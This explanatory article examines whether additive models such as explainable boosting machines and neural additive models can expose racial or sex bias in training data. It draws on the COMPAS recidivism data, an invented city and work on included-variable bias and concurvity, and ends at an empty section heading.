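# Can per-feature models expose discrimination in their training data?

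## Additive models, protected attributes and kinds of bias in data

An additive model is a predictive model whose score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each input feature, such as a person's age, blood pressure or earlier arrests. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the general form in the 1980s as the generalized additive model, or GAM. Because the contributions are separate, a developer can plot each one against the feature's value and read the whole model as a set of graphs, which is attractive when the scores concern patients, borrowers or defendants. Some features may be protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race, sex or nationality, for which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Advocates of additive models hold that a developer can see a model's dependence on such an attribute in its graph and then delete that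 dependence. How far this is true depends on what the graphs measure and on which of several meanings of "bias" a person intends.

### The formula and how to read it

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give the standard form, which in slightly different letters is

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_K(x_K)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_K$ are one person's values on $K$ features, $y$ is the outcome, and $E[y]$ is the average outcome the model predicts for people with those values. Each $f_j$, often called a shape function, takes the value of a single feature and returns a number. Its plot is the feature graph. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every graph is a straight line.

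The link function $g$ connects the sum on the right, which can be any number, to the scale of the outcome. If $y$ is a quantity such as a price, $g$ is usually the identity function, so the sum is the prediction. If $y$ is yes or no, $E[y]$ is a probability $p$ that must stay between 0 and 1, and the usual $g$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.39, and 20% has about −1.39. A contribution of +0.5 on this scale raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but a probability of 5% only to 8%. The same vertical distance on a feature graph can therefore mean a large or a small difference in predicted probability.

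InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, part of the documentation of an open-source software package for such models, works through a tiny case with a numerical outcome. There are three training rows, each with a country and a number, and the outcomes are 450, 550 and 350. The fitted constant is 450, and to get a prediction one looks up the height of each graph and adds:

| Country | Number | Constant | Country's score | Number's score | Prediction |
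|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 7 | 450 | −42.3 | +42.3 | 450 |
| Fiji | 8 | 450 | +84.6 | +15.4 | 550 |
| Peru | 9 | 450 | −42.3 | −57.7 | 350 |

Each column of scores adds up to zero, apart from rounding. This is a convention. Without it, the level of each column would be arbitrary, because one could add 10 to every country score and subtract 10 from every number score without changing any prediction. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that every function averages zero over the training set, so for a numerical outcome the constant equals the average outcome.

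For a protected attribute, this means that the zero line stands for the average training case, not a neutral group. Suppose a model's scores for two otherwise identical people differ by 0.6 depending on their group. If the groups are equally large, the graph has heights of +0.3 and −0.3. If one group makes up a tenth of the data, the heights become +0.54 and −0.06, and the same model looks as if it penalizes the minority and leaves everyone else alone. The distance between the heights is more informative than either height because it is 0.6 in both cases.

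Centring does not remove a second ambiguity. In the table, Fiji and the number 8 occur only together, so a higher score for Fiji and a lower one for 8 (with small adjustments elsewhere) would give the same three predictions. The fitting procedure, not the data, therefore determines how much of the 550 is assigned to the country. Real data are seldom this extreme, but features that overlap heavily create nearly the same ambiguity.

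Some additive models also include a few functions of two features, which a developer can display as heat maps. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with 46 features and added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The InterpretML software includes pairs by default. When a protected attribute is in one of these pairs, its own graph shows only part of its contribution.

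### How the graphs come about

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its functions from many small decision trees, each of which splits the cases on a single feature. The algorithm starts from the constant and computes the residuals, the gaps between actual outcomes and current predictions. It fits a small tree to those residuals using only the first feature and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's function. Then it recomputes the residuals and does the same for the next feature, cycling through all the features thousands of times. Each feature's trees add up to one step-shaped function, which the software stores as a table of scores. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the first implementation. It uses steps so small that the order of the features does not matter, and for best results the paper recommends 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of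 0.01, averaged over many resamples of the data. The cycling affects how much of the prediction the model attributes to each feature. As Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, every feature gets a turn at accounting for the current residual, whereas a greedy algorithm picks the most informative feature each time.

A neural additive model (NAM) uses a small neural network for each function, and each network receives only one feature. In one of the designs that Agarwal and colleagues tested, each network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. The score is the sum of the networks' outputs and a constant, and all the networks train together to reduce the error of that sum. Afterwards the developers subtract each network's average output over the training data so that the graphs centre on zero. Ordinary networks were too smooth to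 follow the sharp jumps in real data, so Agarwal and colleagues devised a hidden unit that can produce them, and then had to regularize it strongly to limit overfitting. They train an ensemble and plot its curves on top of one another so that readers can see where the separate runs agree.

With either method, the graphs are the model. An EBM makes a prediction by adding up the values shown in its graphs and heat maps, and uses nothing else. Tools such as LIME, by contrast, explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single case, and their explanations can be wrong about what the complicated model does.

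The graphs describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but they are limited evidence about the world. Caruana and colleagues studied data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, and their model's graph for asthma showed a lower predicted risk of death. The graph described the model correctly, and the model matched the records, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the model to decide who could safely stay at home would have been dangerous. The graph made the pattern easy to notice, but recognizing it as a problem took medical knowledge from outside the data.

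### Four things people call bias

"Bias" sometimes means a *group gap*, the difference between two groups' average scores. Anyone with the scores and group labels can compute it for any kind of model. An additive model's score is a sum of feature contributions, so its group gap is the sum of the differences between the groups' average contributions for each feature.

*Direct dependence* is the change in a model's score when the protected attribute's value changes and every other feature stays the same. In an additive model without pair terms, this is the difference between two heights on the attribute's graph, and it is the same for everybody. If the attribute is not an input, direct dependence is zero by construction.

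A model can also depend on the attribute through a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about the attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give two examples. Names on a CV reveal gender, and browsing histories can reveal it through a combination of items. They measure how strong a data set's proxies are by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. A proxy may well be a useful predictor in its own right. Earlier arrests can correlate with race and also predict new arrests, and the model has just one curve for earlier arrests, which combines both uses.

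Calling a decision *wrongful discrimination* means judging that it treats people in a way that law or morality forbids. That judgment depends on what the decision is, whom it burdens and whether there is a good enough reason for the difference, and no statistic of the model can settle those questions. Hardly anyone objects to direct dependence on sex in a model of breast cancer risk. A lender whose model omits race but uses postcodes that correlate with race may wrong its applicants even though the model's direct dependence on race is exactly zero. The law draws related distinctions, between disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States and between direct and indirect discrimination in Europe, but these do not correspond neatly to terms in a formula either.

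### The COMPAS data

Much of the published work on additive models and race uses a single data set, which covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial product from the company Northpointe that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The American investigative newsroom ProPublica published the data in 2016. Its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth with court records up to April 2016. Race is recorded as the sheriff's office entered it. Recidivism means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. One widely used file has 7,214 people. A stricter selection has 6,172, of whom 3,175 are Black,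 2,103 white, 31 Asian and 11 Native American, so a graph's height for the last two groups is estimated from very few people.

The data contain two possible targets that are easily confused, the COMPAS score and new arrests. A model describes Northpointe's product if it predicts the score and the county's records if it predicts new arrests.

ProPublica called the score biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black people had a medium or high rating, against 23% of white people. Northpointe answered that the score sorted both groups about equally well, and in ProPublica's own tables 63% of the higher-rated Black defendants and 59% of the higher-rated white ones did have a new arrest. These comparisons concern error rates, while the group gap is the difference in how often each group was rated higher-risk. ProPublica reported that 59% of Black defendants were in the higher-risk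 category, and its tables show 35% for white defendants. None of these numbers measures how much the score depends directly on race.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years but kept those among them who had a new arrest. As a result, the files contain 998 too many recidivists and give a two-year recidivism rate of 45.1% instead of the correct 36.2%. ProPublica applied the same rule to every race, and in a log-odds model an excess of one outcome mainly shifts the constant, so the error should distort the feature graphs less than the predicted rates. Researchers still use the data. For example, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses COMPAS as its real-world case study.

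### Label, measurement and selection bias

A more serious problem with such data is how the justice system produces them. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how pretrial records can differ from the facts that people take them to represent. Three of these differences matter for everything that follows.

*Label bias* occurs when the recorded outcome a model learns from differs from the outcome that matters, and the difference varies systematically by group. Courts care whether a defendant commits another offence, but the data record new arrests. If two groups offend equally often and the police patrol one group's streets more heavily, that group will have more arrests, and a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate it as riskier.

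*Measurement bias* is a systematic difference, by group, in how accurately a feature is recorded. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans, where the police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. Three past arrests on a Black man's record suggested only that he had been living in the city, while three on a white man's record suggested that he was really bad news. The feature has the same value for both men but a different meaning. Arrest counts can also be the label in one model and a feature in another, so the same policing practice can bias both labels and features.

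*Selection bias* is distortion caused by choosing training cases differently across groups. For example, only defendants whom a judge releases can be arrested again before trial, so only they have outcomes in the data. If judges detain Black defendants at a lower level of apparent risk than white defendants, the Black defendants they release will be unusually low-risk. A model fitted to them could then underestimate the risk of the Black defendants who were detained, so selection bias doesn't always disadvantage the group that was treated more harshly.

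Some of these faults do more damage than others. Ceccon and colleagues added them to the training portions of seven data sets and tested the resulting models on data without the added faults. Removing some of the disadvantaged group's records did less harm than the literature usually assumes, while label bias combined with strong proxies was far worse.

### An invented city

Nobody knows the true offending rates behind real records, so researchers can't check a feature graph against them. With an invented city, they can compare the graph with the process that generated the data.

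The city has two groups of equal size, $A = 0$ and $A = 1$. Each resident has a level of recorded arrests

$$x = A + u$$

where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. (Think of $x$ as an index, since it can be fractional or negative.) Each resident also lives in one of two neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood variable $z$ is 1 for 80% of group 1 and for 20% of group 0, and within a group it is unrelated to $x$. The recorded outcome $y$ is a number, say an index of later trouble with the police, so the model needs no log-odds. It comes in two versions:

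$$\text{first version:}\quad y = 2x + A + \text{noise of variance 4}$$

$$\text{second version:}\quad y = 2x + \text{noise}$$

The noise has mean zero and is independent of $A$, $x$ and $z$. Two people with the same recorded arrests but from different groups have different expected outcomes in the first version and the same expected outcome in the second. The neighbourhood is a pure proxy because it appears in neither formula and is related to $y$ only because the groups live in different places.

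Both formulas describe records and don't establish what the residents did. The extra $A$ in the first version might reflect label bias, with the police writing up group 1 for conduct they overlook in group 0, or a real difference in conduct that $x$ doesn't capture. Group 1's higher average on $x$ might also come from conduct or from patrols. Two cities with opposite histories could produce the same table of $A$, $x$, $z$ and $y$, and a developer who fitted an additive model to each would get the same graphs.

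## What the graph for a protected attribute shows

The argument for detecting discrimination by including race in an additive model starts from the model's arithmetic and moves on to the data it learned from:

1. The score is a constant plus the heights of the graphs, with nothing left over.
2. If two people differ only in their recorded race, every graph that does not use race gives them the same height. Any difference between their scores must come from the race graph, or from a pair graph that includes race.
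3. The race graph will be uneven if recorded outcomes differ by race among training cases that are alike on the other features.
4. An uneven race graph is therefore a sign of bias in the data.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by construction, and they give an auditor a real advantage. In a model that mixes all its features, changing the recorded race might raise one person's score and lower another's, so an auditor has to try many cases. In an additive model without pair terms, subtracting one race's value on the graph from another's gives the change in score for everyone. Step 3 is a statistical claim that holds if there is enough data and the fitting procedure does not smooth away small differences. Step 4 depends on facts from outside the model.

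### Race in the COMPAS records

Agarwal and colleagues made this argument with the COMPAS data in the 2021 version of their paper. Their target was recidivism, so their graphs describe the county's records and not Northpointe's score. They trained an ensemble of 100 neural additive models with race as one of the features. The area under the curve was about 0.737, which means that if one picks a recidivist and a non-recidivist at random, the model gives the recidivist the higher score about 74% of the time. (The paper also calls the model as accurate as black-box models on these data, but the accuracy table it cites has no COMPAS column.)

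The race graph was higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the model may be racially biased, that this suggests a bias in the data, and that a developer could correct the model by deleting the race graph after training.

They then treated men and women as separate prediction tasks. In this design each feature has several small networks, and each task takes its own weighted sum of their outputs, so the two sexes can share a curve where their data are similar and have different curves where they aren't. The race curve for men looked much like the original one. In the curve for women, predicted risk was lower for Black women, and higher for white and Hispanic women, than for men of the same race. The severity of the charge also mattered almost twice as much for women. Accuracy for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723, which is well within the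 variation between test runs. Women also make up only 19% of the cases, so the exact shape of their curve is uncertain.

The result still matters for step 2, because a developer who looked only at the original model's single race graph would have missed the pattern among women. That graph mostly described men, who made up 81% of the defendants. Training also penalized large outputs from every feature's network, which pulls all the graphs towards zero and could erase a small difference.

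### What the distance between two heights measures

Suppose there are unlimited data and an additive formula describes them correctly. For a numerical outcome, the distance on the group's graph is then

$$f_A(1) - f_A(0) = E[y \mid A=1, \text{rest}] - E[y \mid A=0, \text{rest}]$$

where "rest" is any fixed set of values for the other features. In words, it is the difference in the average *recorded* outcome between members of the two groups who are alike on everything else in the model. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the corresponding difference in log-odds. If the true difference varies from person to person, as it may between men and women in the COMPAS data, the graph shows a weighted average of the differences.

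Which people count as "alike on everything else in the model" depends on which features the developer included. In the first version of the invented city, where $y = 2x + A$ plus noise, the distance on the group's graph is 1 if the model includes recorded arrests, neighbourhood and group. If the developer leaves out arrests, the distance becomes 3, because group 1's higher average on $x$ now counts towards the group term. Both graphs are correct, but the first compares people with the same recorded arrests and neighbourhood, while the second compares people who need only share a neighbourhood.

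The comparison also covers only people who are in the data. In records from intensive care units, Agarwal and colleagues found a lower predicted risk of death for patients with AIDS. Doctors told them that this was probably right, since AIDS is one of the less dangerous reasons for being in intensive care. The lower risk is relative to other intensive care patients, so it doesn't show that AIDS protects people. Similarly, a race graph from COMPAS compares defendants only with other defendants, all of whom the police had already arrested.

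Agarwal and colleagues warn that additive models are not causal and that the plots do not show *why* a model learned what it did. This is a problem for step 4, because the higher curve for Black defendants could reflect heavier policing after release, differences in income or employment that the data omit, differences in how often people reoffend, or some mixture. As in the invented city, the graph would look the same in each case. The developer has detected a difference in the records that needs an explanation, which is useful but much less than a finding of discrimination.

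### Splitting the gap between two groups

The group's own graph accounts for only part of the group gap. To find how much comes from each feature, write the score as $s = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, take its average in each group, and subtract. The constant cancels, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$E[s \mid A=1] - E[s \mid A=0] = \sum_j \big( E[f_j(x_j) \mid A=1] - E[f_j(x_j) \mid A=0] \big)$$

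This holds however the features are correlated. Centring the graphs doesn't affect it either, because shifting a graph up or down changes both groups' averages by the same amount. Any pair term has its own entry.

For the first version of the city, the centred model has a constant of 1.5 and the following average contributions:

| Feature | Average in group 0 | Average in group 1 | Share of the gap |
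|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded arrests, $x$ | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Group, $A$ | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood, $z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score, with constant | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The arrests graph rises by 2 for each point of $x$, and group 1's average $x$ is one point higher, so arrests contribute 2 to the gap between the groups. The neighbourhoods differ greatly in who lives there, but the neighbourhood graph is flat and contributes nothing. A steep graph would also contribute nothing if the two groups had the same distribution on that feature. In the second version of the city, where $y = 2x$ plus noise, arrests account for the whole gap of 2.

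*Explaining Non-Parametric Additive Models*, a tutorial on explainable boosting machines, applies the formula to American census records from 1994. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using 11 features but not sex. Men's average score is still 1.95 higher than women's on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about seven. The features that contribute most to this gap are relationship, marital status, age, capital gains and working hours. Being married raises the score, and a smaller share of women than men in the data are married. The relationship feature has separate categories for husbands and wives, so it also indicates the sex of many married people. The formula shows that this feature contributes to the gap but doesn't separate the effect of marriage from that of sex.

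Economists have divided wage gaps in a similar way since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published the method now named after them. The usual form fits one linear regression of wages for men and another for women. The "explained" part of the gap comes from differences in average characteristics, such as years of experience, valued at one group's coefficients. The "unexplained" part comes from differences between the two sets of coefficients, and many economists read it as an estimate of discrimination. If the two regressions differ only in their constants, the unexplained part is a group term, and the method agrees with the gap formula above. In the first version of the city, 2 is explained and 1 is unexplained.

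"Explained" is a misleading word because it sounds like "justified". If heavier patrols produced group 1's higher arrests, the injustice is in the explained part.

The split is also less definite when a feature has a different effect in each group. If each point of $x$ in the city instead added 2 to the outcome in group 0 and 3 in group 1, with no separate group term, the gap would still be 3. At group 0's rate, arrests explain 2 of it and leave 1 unexplained, while at group 1's rate they explain all 3. An additive model with a single arrests curve gives 2.5 from arrests and 0.5 from the group, provided $u$ is spread symmetrically around zero. The arithmetic is exact for the fitted model, but the data are compatible with more than one split, and equally accurate fitting methods can produce different graphs for the group.

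### Probabilities, cutoffs and cancellation

The formula divides a gap in scores, not a gap in probabilities, because the relationship between log-odds and probability is not linear. Suppose a person in group 0 has log-odds of 0, and a typical member of group 1 gets 1.5 more from arrests and another 1.5 from the group term. The probability rises from 50% to 95.3%. Whichever contribution is added first accounts for 31.8 percentage points of that rise, and the other accounts for 13.5. The problem is worse with a cutoff. If a court detains everybody with log-odds above 2, neither contribution alone changes the decision, but both together do.

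For this reason, *Explaining Non-Parametric Additive Models* recommends reporting gaps in scores. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but courts and lenders use cutoffs to make decisions, and a defendant will care more about being detained than about log-odds. One way to divide a gap in decisions is to average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. This average, known in cooperative game theory as the Shapley value, is about 22.6 points for each contribution in the example.

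Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use Shapley values to divide rates, such as the share of people a classifier accepts, first between groups and then among the features within each group. The feature contributions add up to the overall disparity, but nobody can read them off a graph because each one averages over many hypothetical sets of features. Using the same census data as the tutorial, they found that age and working hours disadvantage women and marital status disadvantages men according to most of the five attribution methods they compared. In the tutorial's split of the log-odds, marital status favoured men. The two analyses divide different quantities by different methods, so it makes little sense to ask for a feature's share of the gap without specifying which gap.

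The signs of the contributions also matter. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues imagine a lender in whose model income raises acceptance for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing the role of income narrows the gap but lowers acceptance for both. If marital status instead raises men's acceptance and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap and raises women's acceptance.

Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose that in the city $y = 2x - 2A$ plus noise. Arrests then contribute +2 to the gap and the group term contributes −2, so the average scores are equal although the model depends strongly on the group. This could happen if patrols inflated group 1's arrests by one point while the outcome recorded everyone's conduct accurately, in which case the group term would correct for the inflation. An auditor who checked only the overall gap would find no difference between the groups,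 and one who checked only the group's graph might think that the model unfairly favours group 1.

A broader measure makes the cancellation explicit. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, measure how far apart the groups' whole distributions of predictions are. For linear models with normally distributed features, they divide the result into four parts:

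- a direct part, $\gamma^2 \mathrm{Var}(A)$, where $\gamma$ is the coefficient of the group
- an indirect part, the variance between groups of the other features' average contribution
- an interaction, twice the covariance of those two sources
- a structural part, the variance between groups of the *standard deviation* of the scores

With normally distributed $u$, the city gives:

| Outcome formula | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Structural | Total |
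|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2x + A$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| $y = 2x - 2A$ | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 2.25 is the square of half the gap. Squaring creates the interaction, which isn't part of the group term or of arrests alone.

The structural part captures differences between groups that average scores miss. If two groups have the same average score of 0 but standard deviations of 2 and 4, about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second lie above a cutoff of 4. The gap formula gives zero, even though members of the second group are about seven times as likely to be above the cutoff. Tierny and colleagues can divide this broader measure among individual features only approximately, and when features are correlated within groups, the division also includes terms for pairs of features. Of these quantities, only the gap in average scores divides exactly among individual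 features.

### Controls that hide a disparity

The race graph compares people who are alike on the other features, but some of those features arguably should not be held fixed. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls the error of controlling for such features included-variable bias. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees, and the court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial difference in promotions, because the diploma rule produced the difference.

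Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn the case into a small model in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half the employees are Black and half are white, half have diplomas, and race and diploma have a correlation of $\rho$. Only people with diplomas can get a promotion, and their chance rises from 0 to 1 with experience. A regression that includes diploma, experience and their product gives race a coefficient of zero. If the regression leaves out diploma, the coefficient is $\rho/2$. If $\rho$ is −0.4, 30% of Black and 70% of white employees have diplomas, and their promotion rates are 15% and 35%. An additive model of these promotions with a pair term for experience and diploma would have a flat race graph.

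The effect can be large in real data too. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. Controlling for everything the officers recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2. But the controls included items like "furtive movements", which correlated with race and were poor predictors of whether somebody had a weapon.

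Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the long list of controls with one, each person's chance of carrying a weapon, which they estimated from stops that had led to a frisk. When they compared people of different races with the same estimated chance, the odds ratio was about 2. This was higher than the raw figure because the white people whom the police stopped were *more* likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people). The disparity remained when they allowed for an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

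They also built a synthetic version of the data in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. The regression with all the controls correctly showed almost no direct dependence on race. But among people of equal risk, the odds of a frisk still differed by race, with odds ratios of 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, because the simulated officers relied on features that did little to predict weapons. Like the regression, a race graph would correctly show little direct dependence but miss this disparity.

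These are models of human decisions. In a model of outcomes such as new arrests, the corresponding problem is that a feature can itself be biased. Suppose that in the second version of the city, patrols alone caused group 1's extra point of recorded arrests. The graph for group is flat because people with equal $x$ have equal expected $y$, yet the whole gap of 2 comes from policing, through its effect on recorded arrests.

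Defenders of additive models can fairly reply that the arrests graph is as visible as the group's graph, and that the gap formula attributes the 2 to arrests. A developer who looks at all the contributions therefore at least knows where to investigate. But the developer can't treat the flat group graph as proof that there is no discrimination. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, point out that an analyst who controls for a variable implicitly accepts it as free of racial motivation. Controlling for too many variables can hide even deliberate discrimination if the decision maker discriminates through a factor that looks neutral. For example, redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, would disappear from an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood.

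Dropping controls doesn't always solve the problem, because a missing feature can also distort the race graph. If lenders consider payment history, and payment history correlates with race but is absent from the data, race will seem to affect their decisions even if it didn't. The single-control method of Jung and colleagues avoids much of this problem, but it requires a clear goal and a trustworthy record of whether the decision served it. For a frisk, whether the officer found a weapon comes close to such a record. New arrests fall short because the policing that may have tainted the features also produces the arrests, so a risk estimate trained on them would have the same problem.

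### Whether race can vary while all else stays fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the comparison itself. They mainly criticize the use of causal diagrams, but they see the same mistake wherever analysts "adjust for" features that correlate with race or sex. That includes reading a race graph as the effect of race.

In a well-known case from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within departments the difference largely vanished, because women applied more often to departments with few places. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with an arrow from sex to admission, which stands for discrimination, and another path between them through choice of department. To measure discrimination, one imagines changing an applicant's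 sex but not their choice of department.

That operation assumes what philosophers of causation call modularity, which means that each link in the diagram can be changed without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works this way. They argue that many of the things the diagram treats as effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. Without them, only a bodily trait is left, comparable to having size 8 feet. Treating people badly because of their shoe size would be irrational or mean, but sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because it acts on the social meaning of the category. Applied to COMPAS, the objection is that comparing Black and white defendants with the same arrests and charges removes much of what being Black in Broward County involves before measuring "race".

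The dispute continues. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) quotes Kohler-Hausmann's earlier conclusion that "race cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment" and describes two positions that critics have developed from it. Some abandon the counterfactual framework for detecting discrimination, while others hold that studying the effects of race requires making moral judgments. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the more modest demand that anyone who talks about the causal effect of a social category first specify what the category is.

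The objection has little force when the question is whether a score depends directly on the race column. A developer can change the entry in that column, leave the other entries alone, and compute the score again. This only edits a row of data, so the result is a fact about the model under any theory of race. If a lender's model subtracts points for an entry in that column, the applicant has grounds to complain without first settling what race is.

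The objection is a bigger problem for the way people read the split of a gap. If a history of heavier policing is part of what it means to belong to group 1, then the gap in the first version of the city can't be split into 1 due to the group and 2 due to something else.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) proposes a test based on this idea. It compares a person who complains of discrimination with a counterfactual version whose other features also change when the protected attribute does. If we read the city's formula $x = A + u$ causally, moving a person from group 0 to group 1 also raises $x$ by one point. The score then rises by 3 in the first version of the city and by 2 in the second, compared with distances of 1 and 0 on the group's graph. These increases are probably closer to what a resident of group 1 would mean by being treated differently. But the test still treats the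 group as a switch with downstream effects, a picture that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. They would rather begin with a model of what makes up the category, and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

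## Why equally accurate additive models disagree about race and sex

With unlimited data and a correct additive formula, the difference between two racial groups' heights on a race graph would have one right value. But developers have limited records, and their features carry some of the same information, so two fitting methods can predict new arrests about equally well and still produce different race graphs, one nearly flat and the other steep. An auditor who sees only one graph can't tell from it that the other was possible.

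### How the fitting method divides the credit

In the first version of the invented city, where $y = 2x + A$ plus noise, a linear model with arrests, neighbourhood and group has a mean squared error of 4.00, all of it from noise. The best linear model without the group term has an error of about 4.14 and explains 59.6% of the variance in $y$, compared with 61.0% for the model with group. The difference is small because arrests and neighbourhood carry some of the same information as group, so the slopes of their graphs change and replace part of the missing term's effect.

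More generally, removing a group term with coefficient $\gamma$ from a correct linear model raises the mean squared error by

$$\gamma^2 \times \text{(variance of } A \text{ that the other features cannot predict linearly)}$$

In the city, $\gamma$ is 1 and the leftover variance is 0.138. If 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 lived in neighbourhood 1, dropping the group term would raise the mean squared error by about 0.01.

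Group size also matters. An attribute that marks a fraction $p$ of the cases has variance $p(1-p)$, and the leftover variance cannot exceed that. The stricter COMPAS file has 31 Asian defendants out of 6,172 people, so ignoring a group difference of 1 for them would add at most 0.005 to the error. A method that penalizes extra terms will therefore readily drop a term for a small group, even if the difference is large for the people in it.

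Statisticians call this kind of overlap concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) defines it as the case where some function of one feature approximately equals a sum of functions of the others. Adding a multiple of that function to the first feature's graph and subtracting the same multiple of the other functions from their graphs leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

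Zhang and colleagues give an example with simulated data. The formula for the outcome contains three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and $X_5$ is the square of another feature, $X_3$, plus a little noise. Neural additive models fitted to those three features had a root mean squared error of 0.528 on test data. Models that received $X_3$ instead of $X_5$ had an error of 0.539, and the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Yet the second set of models has a clear graph for $X_3$, which isn't in the outcome formula, and no graph for $X_5$, which is.

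When the predictions are this similar, details of the training procedure determine how large an effect the model assigns to each feature. For example, when an explainable boosting machine trains on the first version of the city, its first tree for group estimates that outcomes are about 3 higher in group 1. Its first tree for neighbourhood estimates a difference of about 1.8, although neighbourhood has no effect of its own. Later rounds reduce the effect assigned to neighbourhood, but some of it remains if training stops early. A greedy method begins with recorded arrests, which alone can reduce the error from 10.25 to 4.20. Adding all the other features can then reduce it by only another 0.20, and a stopping rule may end training before the model achieves that full reduction.

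In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) try to remove the ambiguity by penalizing a neural additive model for correlations between its features' contributions. In one test, the outcome equaled one feature, and a second feature was an exact copy of the first. The model used both features when trained without the penalty, but relied on only one when trained with it, and which one depended on the random starting weights. When the correlation between the features was 0.9, the penalized model usually relied on the feature that equaled the outcome.

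If the two features were race and a very close proxy, this choice would decide whether the race graph is flat. Siems and colleagues leave the consequences for fairness to future work. They found little correlation between the features' contributions in the Adult data, the 1994 census records from the income example. But their measure averages over all pairs of features, so it could miss a single strongly correlated pair, such as sex and the relationship feature, which has categories for husbands and wives.

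### Different race graphs from the same COMPAS records

Chang and colleagues compared nine additive fitting methods on ten data sets. One method was a greedy version of the EBM called "best-first". For COMPAS, they used the stricter file, with six features and recidivism as the outcome.

The best-first EBM had an area under the curve of 74.5%, against 74.3% for both the ordinary EBM and a spline model, which builds its graphs from smooth curves. Each figure had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points across five random splits of the data, so the differences in accuracy are too small to favor any of the models. But the spline model's race graph implied a strong racial difference, and the ordinary EBM also showed clear effects of race and sex, while the best-first EBM showed almost no effect of either. A developer who picked the model with the highest score would have used the best-first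 EBM and might have concluded that the records contained no racial difference.

Chang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two EBMs to sparsity, a method's tendency to rely on few features. To measure it, they strip a fitted model down to its constant and put the graphs back one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most. They plot the test error after each step, rescaled to start at 100 and end at 0, and call the normalized area under this curve the model's *feature density*. A model that uses only one or two features has a density near 0, and one that relies on all its features equally has a density near 50. Averaged over the ten data sets, the density was 20.4 for the ordinary EBM and 16.2 for the best-first version.

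But sparsity can't be the whole explanation. On COMPAS, the spline model had a density of 17.3 and FLAM, a method that penalizes jumps in the graphs, had 17.2. Both are much closer to the best-first EBM's 17.0 than to the ordinary EBM's 18.3, yet both still showed a racial difference. Density summarizes the whole model, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether a method has neglected race.

### Who loses accuracy when a model neglects race or sex

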